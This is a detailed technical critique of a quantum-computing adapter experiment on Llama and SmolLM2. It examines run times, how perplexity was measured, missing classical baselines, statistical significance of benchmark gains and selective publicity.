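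Each shot of a wide circuit returns 128 bits. The software splits them into 64 pairs and counts the outcomes for each pair separately. Each circuit handles 64 slices, so 16 circuits cover the 1,024 slices of one token.

The packed circuit ran as 64 separate two-qubit circuits side by side, because no gate connects one pair of qubits to another. The state of all 128 qubits can therefore always be written as 64 lists of four amplitudes, or 256 numbers in total. A general state of 128 qubits has 2¹²⁸ amplitudes, more than any ordinary computer could store. IBM (2025) advertises the San Sebastián computer for algorithms "surpassing the capabilities of classical brute-force simulation", but the adapter never creates a state that takes that many numbers to describe.

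### How long it took

| Task | Quantum circuits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One slice | 1 two-qubit circuit | about 4 seconds |
| One token | 16 packed circuits | 3 minutes 6 seconds |
| One full sequence | 1,328 packed circuits | about 264 minutes |

Almost none of the 4 seconds reported for a single slice is spent on computation. According to IBM's *Workload usage*, each job has about 2 seconds of overhead, and each shot adds a delay, normally 250 microseconds, plus the time to run the circuit. For 8,192 shots, the delays add up to 2.05 seconds, so overhead and delays alone come to about 4.05 seconds, which matches the reported time.

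Without packing, 1,024 circuits at 4 seconds each would take about 68 minutes per token. Packing runs 64 slices at once, but the reported time of 3 minutes 6 seconds is only about 22 times faster. A packed circuit took about 12 seconds on average, three times as long as an unpacked one, even though its gates run in parallel and IBM's formula gives nearly the same time for both. The extra time probably went to compiling the circuits, transferring data and computing the rest of Llama.

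At 16 circuits per token, 1,328 circuits cover a full sequence of 83 tokens. This sequence includes the user's prompt and the standard markers that chat software puts around it, so the answer was shorter than 83 tokens. The adapter has to process the prompt too, because later tokens use the value vectors of earlier ones. Llama can store those vectors, so each token needs to go through the adapter only once.

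The team doesn't give totals for the arithmetic, but they can be derived in the same way. With 1,024 slices at each of 83 positions, the run required 84,992 multiplications of a 4 by 4 matrix by a vector. Each of these takes 16 ordinary multiplications, so the total is about 1.4 million, plus about a million additions. A laptop could do this in around a millisecond. The value projection that follows the adapter runs on ordinary hardware and needs about 4.2 million multiplications for a single token, about three times as many as the quantum processor did in almost four and a half hours.

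Multiverse Computing writes that each answer required "thousands of circuits". This sequence required 1,328 packed circuits, or about 85,000 if each pair of qubits is counted as a separate circuit.

The team ran each generation in a single session, which reserves the processor for one user. This let the team keep the same calibration throughout and avoid queuing again for every token. Without a session, repeated queuing would have been necessary because the software can't prepare the circuits for the next token until the model has chosen the current one. Sessions were limited to 90 minutes by default, but the team raised the limit for the longer Llama runs. IBM counts the full elapsed time of a session as usage, even when the processor is idle.

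The hardware run was limited to one adapter and short texts because of these times. At the same speed, a text of 100,000 tokens would take about seven months. The team also tested a version of Llama with 192 adapters, which would need at least 3,072 packed circuits per token on the quantum processor, or about ten hours per token.

### The runs with SmolLM2

The team also ran the smaller model, SmolLM2, on quantum hardware. Its activation vector has 576 entries, which divide into 144 slices, compared with Llama's 1,024. One generation of 129 tokens took 387 circuits and finished within the 90-minute session.

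The 387 circuits used in the generation work out to three per token. With 64 slices per circuit, the first two cover 128 slices and the third covers the remaining 16. The team's description of its SmolLM2 method instead mentions 72 slices per circuit, which would need only two circuits per token and 258 in total, so this generation seems to have used 64. Either total is enough for only one adapter, although the team also trained versions of SmolLM2 with adapters at all 210 possible sites.

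Most of the SmolLM2 runs took place on the San Sebastián machine, and some on a second IBM processor, the 127-qubit ibm_strasbourg. The team calls the Strasbourg runs cross-validation and dates them to February and March 2025. IBM and the Basque Government announced the San Sebastián installation only in March 2025 and inaugurated it in October. If the dates are right, the Strasbourg runs came first and can't have been checks on results from San Sebastián. They suggest that the method isn't tied to one chip, but only for the small model, since all the Llama runs used ibm_basquecountry.

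### What "end-to-end" means

The team and the company both describe the inference as "end-to-end" on quantum hardware. The work was in fact divided like this:

| Part of the work | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Training the adapter | Ordinary hardware |
| Llama's original weights, in all 32 transformer blocks | Ordinary hardware |
| Storing lengths and signs, compiling circuits | Ordinary hardware |
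| Preparing, rotating and measuring the slices | Quantum processor |
| Turning counts back into a vector | Ordinary hardware |
| Choosing the next word | Ordinary hardware |
| Measuring perplexity on WikiText | Ordinary hardware |

"End-to-end" can therefore only mean that the quantum processor computed the adapter for every token in the prompt and answer, and that the measured values went into the rest of the model. The circuit count supports this, since 1,328 is 16 times 83.

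Balauca, Balauca and Iftene (2025) use the term more broadly in *Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware*, applying it to small language models that they trained and evaluated on IBM quantum processors. To train a circuit, they shifted all its parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, measured the loss both times and used the difference to decide how to adjust the parameters. Quantum circuits did a much larger share of the computation than in the Llama experiment, though an ordinary layer still converted the measurements into predictions. The task was also far simpler. One dataset consists of artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 24 words.

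Amoussou and colleagues describe what they ran on the same type of processor in the company's November experiment. The quantum circuits processed the first token of the prompt for five versions of their model. For one version, the circuits also ran at every step of two 15-token generations. The researchers compared the measured values with an exact simulation throughout both generations.

The team doesn't say how many times it repeated the Llama generations on the quantum processor in the May experiment. Repetition matters because shot noise makes each run slightly different. If two candidates for the next token have almost the same probability, a small error in the value vectors can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. A sequence of 83 tokens took more than four hours, so repeating a run many times would have taken a long time. Without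 the number of runs and their outcomes, readers can't tell how reliably the hardware version gives the same answer to the same prompt.

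## How much perplexity fell, and how that was measured

The team reports WikiText perplexity for the base model and for five modified versions:

| Version of Llama | Added parameters | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 8.877 | |
| One quantum adapter | 6,144 | 8.752 | −1.41% |
| The same adapter with simulated hardware noise | 6,144 | 8.759 | −1.33% |
| One orthogonal matrix for all 4,096 entries, with the sign rule | 8.38 million | 8.618 | −2.92% |
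| One unconstrained matrix for all 4,096 entries | 16.77 million | 8.585 | −3.29% |
| 192 quantum adapters | about 1.18 million | 8.393 | −5.45% |

The team reports a 1.43% drop for the single adapter, but a fall from 8.877 to 8.752 is a drop of 1.41%. Rounding in the two perplexities can't explain the difference. The team probably divided the drop by the final perplexity instead of the starting one by mistake, which gives 1.43%. The error makes no practical difference.

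The team doesn't report the parameter count for the last row, so the figure is an estimate. The 192 adapters work out to six in each of the 32 transformer blocks, which have seven possible sites each. Six of the seven weight matrices take an input of 4,096 entries, while the last one in the feed-forward layer takes 14,336. If the team skipped that one, the adapters have 6,144 parameters each, or 1,179,648 in total.

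The large orthogonal matrix at the same site has 1,365 times as many parameters as the quantum adapter but lowers perplexity only about twice as much. Spreading 192 small adapters through the whole model lowers perplexity more than the unconstrained matrix does, with about a fourteenth of its parameters, though this version scored worse on some question-answering benchmarks. The 192 adapters reduce the logarithm of perplexity only about four times as much as the single adapter does, so a typical site probably contributes much less than the single adapter's site, which the team picked partly for its results on WikiText.

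### What a drop of 1.4% amounts to

The logarithm of perplexity is an average penalty per word, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. The adapter lowers this penalty from 2.183 to 2.169 nats per word, a difference of 0.014 nats or 0.02 bits. On average, this multiplies the probability of the correct word by 1.014, so a probability of 20% would rise to about 20.3%.

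The reduction can also be expressed as bytes saved when compressing text. A program that compresses text using a language model's predictions needs at least as many bits per word as the model's penalty measured in bits. WikiText's test set contains 60 articles with a total of 245,569 words and punctuation marks, or about 4,100 per article, according to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the dataset. The base model could compress an average article to about 1,610 bytes, and the adapter would save another 10 bytes.

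These figures are per word, because the team used a standard evaluation program that adds up the penalties for all tokens and divides by the number of words. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a different perplexity for the same predictions. For example, Amoussou and colleagues report 8.810 per word and 8.672 per token for the unmodified Qwen3-30B, the model in the company's November experiment. That gap is larger than the improvement in Llama, from 8.877 to 8.752. The two Llama figures are comparable because the team computed both in the same way, but neither can be compared with a Llama perplexity from another paper without checking the method.

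### Where the perplexities were computed

Multiverse Computing used an ordinary computer, not quantum hardware, to measure the drop in perplexity from 8.877 to 8.752. The team writes in the preprint's methods section that computing perplexity for a large dataset is "prohibitively costly on quantum hardware", so it simulated the effect of noise instead. The company's announcement suggests otherwise, because it reports the drop "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU", its term for the quantum processor.

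At the speed of the Llama runs, running the test set would have taken at least 17 months. In November, Amoussou and colleagues called the same measurement "out of reach by a wide margin" for their own model, which would have needed about a million submissions to the processor. They describe their perplexities as "simulated numbers throughout".

The caption of the preprint's Llama results reads "All results use the ibm_basquecountry backend", which can't be literally true. The base model contains no quantum circuit, and a matrix for all 4,096 entries would need a 12-qubit circuit far too long for the processor. The preprint also describes 8.752 as the noiseless value, and no real quantum processor is noiseless.

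The preprint therefore supports a narrower claim than the company's post. The quantum processor computed the adapter while Llama generated some short texts. Separately, ordinary computers calculated how the adapter changes perplexity, once exactly and once with simulated noise.

For the noisy version, the team used the San Sebastián processor's error rates and assumed that each gate has a small chance of scrambling the state of its qubits. It then added misreadings and shot noise. Perplexity rose from 8.752 to 8.759, which cancels about 6% of the adapter's gain. An effect this small is plausible for such short circuits.

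The simulation may underestimate the hardware's errors. Amoussou and colleagues compared a simulation based on the same processor's calibration data with real measurements, and the hardware values were 3.4 to 3.6 times further from the exact ones than the simulation predicted. Their circuits had eight qubits and 28 two-qubit gates, while a slice in the Llama adapter has two qubits and three such gates, so the discrepancy may be smaller for Llama. A pessimistic estimate would assume that all the errors were 3.5 times larger and that the resulting increase in perplexity grew with their square. Noise would then add about 0.09 to perplexity instead of 0.007, leaving a reduction of about 0.04, roughly a third of the reported one.

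The team had measured values for all 83 tokens of a Llama sequence, and could have partly checked the effect of hardware noise by comparing the resulting probabilities with those from an exact calculation on the same tokens. In November, the company's researchers made a similar comparison for two prompts, using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the unmodified model's predictions. On one prompt, the divergence was 0.14 with values from the processor and 0.04 with exact values. On the other, it was 0.81 and 1.15 in two sessions on the processor, and 0.71 with exact values. Hardware noise clearly affected the predictions in that design. The team reports no such comparison for Llama, so the effect of real noise on that model's probabilities is unknown.

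### No classical adapter of the same size

The team compares its quantum adapter with an unconstrained matrix that has about 2,730 times as many parameters. The adapter achieves 43% of the matrix's improvement.

The large matrix is an easy baseline to beat, however, because most of its parameters are redundant. It has no sign rule, so it could be merged into the value projection, which has only about 4.2 million entries. Retraining the value projection itself would give the same range of possible results with a quarter of the parameters. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well a small classical adapter would do, because the returns from extra parameters at this site diminish so quickly.

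The usual small classical adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices. In the smallest version, with rank one, the correction consists of two lists of numbers, a and b:

$$y = Wx + b\,(a^{T}x)$$

The product aᵀx is a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x. The adapter multiplies the list b by this number and adds the result to the value vector. For Llama's value projection, a has 4,096 entries and b has 1,024, so a rank-one LoRA has 5,120 parameters, about a sixth fewer than the quantum adapter. Once trained, the LoRA can also be merged into the value projection, where it adds no extra computation.

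A rank-one LoRA can use information from all 4,096 entries of the activation vector at once but can only change the value vector along one fixed direction, whereas the quantum adapter can change the value vector in many directions but mixes only four neighbouring entries at a time. It isn't obvious in advance which would lower perplexity more. The team cites LoRA in its preprint but doesn't report a run with it. An even simpler control would multiply each entry of the activation vector by its own trained factor, using just 4,096 parameters.

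Without such a control, almost any set of a few thousand trained parameters at this site might have achieved the same 1.4%. The adapted model was trained on two billion tokens of text while the base model received no additional training, so comparing them mixes the effect of the adapter's design with the effect of the extra training.

The company's later experiment suggests that the extra training matters. Amoussou and colleagues removed one transformer block from the middle of Qwen3-30B and trained a classical replacement with 8,193 parameters, made of their "mixers" without any quantum circuits. Deleting the block alone raised perplexity per token on WikiText from 8.672 to 8.791. Adding the classical replacement lowered it to 8.315, 4.1% below the original model's perplexity.

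Perplexity fell 4.1% when a classical component with 8,193 parameters replaced a transformer block with 623 million, but the component probably doesn't do the block's job better. The researchers attribute the gain to the block's low importance and to the training text, and they warn that gains over an untrained base model don't demonstrate a new capability. When they used the same component to replace a more important block near the start of the model, it gave no improvement and did worse than deleting the block. The 4.1% figure can't be applied to Llama because the model, the training and the component's location all differ. But it shows that a purely classical component of about the same size as the quantum adapter can produce a larger drop in perplexity on the same test.

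*SQUARE* (Roh, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that the Llama experiment lacks, between a quantum circuit and classical alternatives given the same data and training procedure. The researchers attached a small simulated quantum circuit to frozen language models and trained it on eight artificial classification tasks, in which the correct label depended on how features of the text interact. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The circuit got 75.7% of the answers right on average, compared with 72.7% for a classical model made of successive rotations with the same number of parameters, and 73.6% for the best classical alternative in that test.

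An experiment like this can show that a particular way of arranging a small number of parameters is useful. Roh and colleagues conclude only that, since ordinary software can also compute their circuit exactly. The Llama results don't support even that conclusion, because the team tested no other arrangement with a similar number of parameters.

### Adaptation to Wikipedia

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that editors have rated "Good" or "Featured". English Wikipedia also supplied 22% of the adapter's training text, so part of the improvement may come from adapting Llama to the kind of text the team tested it on.

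This problem would be most direct if the test articles appeared in the training text, but the team doesn't report checking for that. Amoussou and colleagues did check in November, when they trained on a similar mixture of Wikipedia and educational web pages. They looked for runs of 13 consecutive words (13-grams) that occurred in both the test set and the training text. None of the 205,974 13-grams in the WikiText test set appeared in the part of the mixture they used for training, but 9.0% appeared in the full pool of Wikipedia text that part came from.

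The November experiments used at most 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens. The Llama adapter's training text was about 200 times as long, so the absence of overlap between training and test text in November doesn't show that there was none in May. Some overlap is likely if the team drew on the same pool. This probably isn't a serious problem in itself, because 6,144 parameters can't store many passages.

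Adaptation to the style of Wikipedia is harder to dismiss, because encyclopaedia articles are very regular. They open by defining their subject, give dates and measurements in standard formats, and rarely address the reader. An example in Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* begins with the heading "Gold dollar" between equals signs, followed by a sentence explaining what a gold dollar was. Making such sentence patterns slightly more probable throughout the text could be enough for an average gain of 0.014 nats per word.

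Another possible explanation is that the adapter partly reversed a side effect of Meta's training. The experiment used Llama's Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Such training tends to make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary documents, and the adapter was trained mostly on web pages and encyclopaedia articles, which may have undone some of that loss. The gain would then be real, but it would mostly restore an ability the model had before. Running the same test on the version without Meta's additional training would help to settle this.

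The November experiment also gives an idea of how much the choice of test text matters. These are the results for the classical component with 8,193 parameters, measured per token:

| Text | Unmodified Qwen3-30B | With the classical component | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the training text | 8.120 | 7.800 | −3.9% |
| WikiText-2 | 8.672 | 8.315 | −4.1% |
| C4 | 14.305 | 13.853 | −3.2% |

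The component helped about as much on WikiText as on the text it had been trained on. Its gain on C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages, was about three-quarters as large. If the same proportion held for Llama, its perplexity on C4 would fall by about 1.1%, and the improvement would be mostly general, with a smaller part specific to Wikipedia. The Llama adapter could behave differently, though.

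A drop in perplexity on C4 would show that the gain isn't limited to Wikipedia, but not that it extends beyond web prose, because C4 consists of filtered web pages, as does 58% of the Llama adapter's training text. To show that the gain extends further, the team would need to test on material unlike anything in the training mixture, such as novels, legal judgments or speech transcripts. It could also train a second adapter without the Wikipedia portion and see how much of the gain on WikiText remains. If most of the gain disappeared, adaptation to Wikipedia would be the main explanation.

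The team also used WikiText to choose the adapter's location, which is another reason to test on a separate text. Amoussou and colleagues ranked their model's layers on the WikiText test set too, and they acknowledge that this can favour the modified models on that set. When they repeated the ranking on separate text, they got nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is reassuring for their model, but the Llama team reports no equivalent check.

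### Could the drop be chance?

The team gives no error bars for its Llama perplexities and doesn't mention repeating the training. Perplexity can vary randomly with both the choice of test text and the training run.

A different set of 60 articles would give a different perplexity, because some articles are harder to predict than others. For the unmodified Qwen3-30B, Amoussou and colleagues put the 95% interval on WikiText at 8.417 to 8.935, or about 3% either way. That margin is larger than the 1.4% change in Llama's perplexity, but most of this variation cancels when both versions of a model are scored on the same articles, because an article that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. In a direct comparison on the same articles, one of their modified models was 0.9% worse than the original, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.3%. The Llama comparison also uses the same articles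 for both versions, so its 1.4% difference is probably too large to be due to the choice of articles.

Training can also give different results each time, because software uses random numbers, determined by a number called the seed, to set starting values and order the text. When the November team trained its quantum component three times at an important layer, WikiText perplexity ranged from 9.230 to 9.387, a spread of 1.7%. In the less important middle of the model, changing the seed altered perplexity by less than 0.2%.

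The Llama adapter should be closer to the stable case. If all its parameters started at zero, as in the group's earlier description of the method, only the order of the text could vary between runs. A few repeated runs would confirm this, and training one small adapter takes little compute compared with training a language model. Using several seeds would matter most in a comparison with LoRA, because two small adapters could easily differ by only a few tenths of a percent.

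The drop on WikiText is therefore probably real. It is less clear what caused it and whether it would appear on other kinds of text.

### What "reduced uncertainty" means

Live Science describes the experiment as a method "to reduce uncertainty" in AI systems, then explains the result in terms of perplexity. This wording has some basis, since *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) defines perplexity as a measure of a model's uncertainty when predicting a given text. In everyday language, though, reduced uncertainty suggests an AI system that is more reliable or better at indicating when it might be wrong, and perplexity doesn't measure either of these.

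Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next, so it doesn't measure how certain the model is. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 98% and "Canberra" 1%. The model is almost certain, but the penalty for "Canberra" is high, at 4.6 nats. If further training changed the probabilities to 60% and 30%, the penalty would fall to 1.2 nats. Perplexity would improve because the model had become less certain, and "Sydney" would still be its most likely answer.

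Two other measurements come closer to what readers may have in mind:

- Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct.
- Hallucination rates show how often a model states something false as if it were fact. Measuring them requires checking the model's answers against known facts.

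Lower perplexity can accompany better calibration and fewer hallucinations, but it doesn't guarantee either. Researchers usually test truthfulness separately. For example, *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a study of how storing Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct at lower precision affects it, uses WikiText-2 perplexity to measure the general quality of the model's predictions and TruthfulQA to measure truthfulness. The quantum adapter's team reports neither calibration nor hallucination rates for Llama.

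Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written. It doesn't measure the model's own output, although Live Science also writes that a system with high perplexity is "mathematically more likely to produce erratic outputs". How erratic a model's output is depends partly on how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. The same model, with the same perplexity on WikiText, can produce repetitive text if the software always picks the most likely word and incoherent text if it often picks unlikely ones.

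## Whether the model answers questions better

Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model gets facts right, so the team also gave Llama questions with known answers. The base model and the adapted model scored almost the same on whole sets of questions. Multiverse Computing's announcement featured two questions that only the adapted model got right.

### The two featured questions

Both questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free sources. MMLU covers elementary mathematics, US history and law as well as science, though the company describes it as a test of expert-level scientific knowledge.

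| Question | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the jovian planets have rings? | Saturn | All of the above |
| Gene flow between populations results in: | Disruption of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium | Increase in genetic homogeneity |

The jovian planets (Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune) all have rings, although Saturn's are the best known. Gene flow is the movement of genes from one population to another, for example through migration, and it makes the populations more alike. The base model's biology answer is wrong according to the answer key, but it isn't absurd. Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium is a state in which gene frequencies stay constant from one generation to the next, and one of its textbook conditions is no gene flow.

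The team confirmed both of the adapted model's answers on the quantum processor.

### Asking the same question 20 times

A language model picks words according to their probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The team had each model answer each question 20 times at each of three temperatures. As in distillation, the software divides the model's score for each word by the temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high one it picks others more often.

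The table below converts the team's reported percentages of correct answers to counts. The last column uses Fisher's exact test to give the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally likely to answer correctly.

| Question | Temperature | Base model | Adapted model | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | Lowest | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.007% |
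| Astronomy | Middle | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20% |
| Astronomy | Highest | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20% |
| Biology | Lowest | 0 of 20 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0.001% |
| Biology | Middle | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 19% |
| Biology | Highest | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 51% |

The gaps at the lowest temperature are far too large to be luck. Any one of the other four gaps could easily be chance, since confirming a difference between 35% and 60% correct would usually take 60 or 70 answers from each model. But the adapted model did better in all four. In total it gave 43 correct answers out of 80, against 25 out of 80 for the original model, and a gap that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The adapter probably makes the right answer to these two questions more likely.

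The shift in the model's preferences may still be slight, because a low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and, at a temperature of 1, gives the right one a probability of 48%. At a temperature of 0.1, it would pick the right answer 31% of the time. If an adapter raised the 48% to 52%, the 31% would become 69%, so a change of four percentage points would look like a change of 38.

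Multiverse Computing writes that the results "remained consistent" across temperatures and don't come from "a single lucky generation". The results don't depend on one lucky generation, but they were consistent only in that the adapted model did better than the base model at every temperature. The base model also answered the astronomy question correctly in a quarter to a third of its attempts, and at the highest temperature the adapted model got the biology question wrong more often than right.

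The team probably used an ordinary computer for most of these answers. The adapted model gave 120 of them, which would have taken about three weeks on the quantum processor at the speed of the 83-token run.

### Scores on whole benchmarks

| Benchmark | Base model | One quantum adapter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| BoolQ | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.4% | 70.4% |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The team lists it as a benchmark too, but reports a result only for SmolLM2, a smaller model.

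The gain on MMLU is 0.2 percentage points, or about 28 more correct answers out of 14,079 questions. Because the team rounded both scores to one decimal place, the actual number could be between about 14 and 42.

A different set of equally hard questions would have given slightly different scores. For a score of 69.3% on 14,079 questions, the standard error is √(0.693 × 0.307/14,079), or about 0.39 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, the MMLU gain is only half a standard error, and researchers normally look for a gain of about two standard errors.

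The rule may be too strict here because, as with the WikiText articles, much of the variation cancels when two versions of one model answer the same questions. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The team doesn't report this number, so the table below shows four possible cases, each with a net gain of 28. The last column is the probability that an adapter with no overall effect would produce a difference of at least 28 in either direction.

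| Answers that changed | Turned right | Turned wrong | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 140 (1%) | 84 | 56 | 2% |
| About 280 (2%) | 154 | 126 | 11% |
| About 700 (5%) | 364 | 336 | 31% |
| About 1,410 (10%) | 719 | 691 | 47% |

Unless the adapter changed very few answers, it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected, and the gain is within sampling error.

Research on compressed models suggests that small modifications often change more answers than the overall score indicates. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, stored the weights of several language models at lower precision and tested them on seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2% of the original, but every method except the mildest switched many answers between right and wrong, in some cases more than 13% of all answers. The Llama adapter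 acts on a single layer, so it may change fewer answers.

Damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. With one 4-bit method, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. A wrong answer that changes has a fair chance of becoming correct.

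In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found a similar pattern in the choice of the next token. When the top two candidates were close, compression reduced the top candidate's lead about as often as it increased it. An answer can therefore change from wrong to right without the model becoming better at the subject.

The BoolQ gain of 0.4 points is also too small to mean much, because Amoussou and colleagues give standard errors of 0.4 to 1.5 points on seven benchmarks that include BoolQ and HellaSwag. BoolQ's training questions made up 1% of the text used to train the Llama adapter, so even a clear gain could have come from practice with that type of question.

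*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors and a question-by-question comparison when comparing two models. The Llama team could do this without new experiments if it kept the individual answers. The comparison would show how many MMLU answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and whether the net gain of 28 correct answers is more than noise.

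### Why successful examples don't show higher accuracy

Multiverse Computing's post shows two answers that the adapter corrected and none that it made wrong. Anyone who searches a large benchmark for improvements will find some, even if the model has become worse overall. If the two numbers were swapped in the case where 5% of MMLU answers changed, 336 answers would have become right and 364 wrong. Accuracy would have fallen, but Multiverse could still have chosen its examples from 336 improvements.

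Asking the selected questions again doesn't solve this problem. Wang distinguishes between prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The 20 repetitions of the same two questions reduce prediction noise but give no information about data noise.

Many of the possible successes would also be lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a language model taking a multiple-choice test either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options, there is one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. Llama got 30.7% of MMLU wrong, so about 10% of the questions, or some 1,440, would be lucky guesses. Real models don't guess this evenly, but the estimate shows how many answers might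 change even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

Harmon and colleagues also point out that a newly correct answer often means a model has become better at using knowledge it already had. This is the more likely explanation for the question about the planets. The base model sometimes answered it correctly, so it probably had the relevant information, and 6,144 parameters have little room for new facts about astronomy.

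The preprint is more careful than the publicity. It concludes that a user can receive a better response "in some cases", and the two featured questions support this. The astronomy answer improved from mostly wrong to mostly right at all three temperatures. The benchmark scores suggest that, on other questions, the adapted model would give worse answers about as often as better ones.

Live Science reports that the scientists "increased accuracy". The MMLU and BoolQ scores rose by a few tenths of a point, too little to establish that accuracy improved, and the HellaSwag score didn't change. The article gives none of these scores and relies on the two questions and the drop in perplexity. Its headline says the model correctly answered questions "that the base model couldn't", but the base model answered both correctly in some attempts.

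The article quotes Aizpurua as saying "you add something quantum and suddenly it answers correctly". This fairly describes the two examples, but almost any small change to a model, including storing its weights less precisely, can correct some answers.

### With 192 adapters, better prediction but worse reasoning

The version of Llama with 192 adapters had a much lower perplexity than the version with one, meaning it predicted ordinary text better, but it did worse on reasoning benchmarks. The team treats this as a trade-off between fluency and reasoning.

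Such a trade-off is possible because perplexity counts every word in a text equally, whereas an MMLU score depends only on which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability after each question. A model can therefore improve at thousands of routine predictions and still choose the wrong letter more often.

The training text probably contributed, because adapting Llama to web pages and encyclopaedia articles may undo some of the gains from Meta's instruction training. One small adapter can't undo much, but 192 of them, spread over all the model's transformer blocks, can undo much more.

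Harmon and colleagues observed a loss of this kind in models that developers had trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics. These models gave wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly, and they became worse at following instructions. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might add a block of code to its answer.

Perplexity and accuracy also diverged in the company's November experiment, which was more controlled. Amoussou and colleagues removed an important transformer block near the start of Qwen3-30B and trained a replacement, either their quantum component or an ordinary neural network of nearly the same size. They trained both on a mixture of web data similar to the one used for Llama. In WinoGrande, one of the tests, the model must choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

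| Version of Qwen3-30B | WikiText perplexity | WinoGrande | LAMBADA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.672 | 72.8% | 71.1% | 88.5% |
| Block deleted | 11.941 | 66.3% | 65.3% | 88.1% |
| Quantum component | 9.309 | 71.5% | 66.8% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 9.008 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 83.0% |

Deleting the block raised perplexity sharply but barely affected BoolQ. Both replacements reversed most of the increase in perplexity and recovered most of the lost accuracy on WinoGrande, but they lowered the BoolQ score by about five points. Because the quantum and ordinary versions lost almost the same amount, Amoussou and colleagues suspect that the training text caused the drop, rather than the design of either component.

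The same cause could explain the results with 192 adapters, although the two experiments differ in many ways and the Llama mixture included some BoolQ questions. The team could test this by retraining the 192 adapters with a larger share of conversations and worked problems. If the reasoning scores recovered, the training text would be the main cause; otherwise, the number of adapters or their locations would be more likely.

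For the version with the largest reported drop in perplexity, the team does not report benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether that version is slightly or much worse than the base model at answering questions.

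## What the experiments on a smaller model show

The team ran most of its controlled comparisons on SmolLM2, which is small enough that training dozens of versions is practical. These experiments also produced the preprint's most striking figure, an "83% recovery" of the quality lost in compression.

### Damaging the model first

Compressing SmolLM2 from 135 million to 94.8 million parameters raised its perplexity on WikiText from 24.10 to 35.31. To recover the lost performance, the team then trained adapters at up to 210 sites, seven in each of the model's 30 transformer blocks.

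An improvement is easier to see in a damaged model. With an intact model, nobody knows how much better its predictions could get, and a small adapter may have little to add. The compressed model does 11.21 points worse than the original, whose performance shows what a model with 135 million parameters can achieve. The team can therefore measure any gain as a share of that gap.

The drawback is that many kinds of retraining repair a damaged model. In an extreme case, *PERP* (2023) deleted the smallest weights in OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, and then retrained only its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Biases make up about 0.03% of the model's parameters, but retraining them recovered most of the lost performance.

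Classical adapters can also repair damaged models. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) stores some of a model's weights with only 2 bits each, freezes these damaged weights and trains LoRA adapters to match the undamaged model's predictions. Adapters on the damaged layers worked better than adapters elsewhere. *Recover-LoRA* (2025) uses adapters to repair models that lost accuracy because of errors in saving them to a file.

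Repairing SmolLM2 is therefore evidence for the quantum adapter only if the adapter does better than such methods. *The Functional Structure of Post-Compression Recovery in Low-Rank LLMs* (2026) describes a fair comparison. Every method gets about 11 million trainable parameters, to within 5%, and uses the same training passages in the same order, and the researchers repeat the training with three seeds. The SmolLM2 study has no LoRA run and no run that simply continues training the compressed model. Amoussou and colleagues acknowledge that their November study also lacks a "healed" model, meaning one that researchers retrain after removing parts of it.

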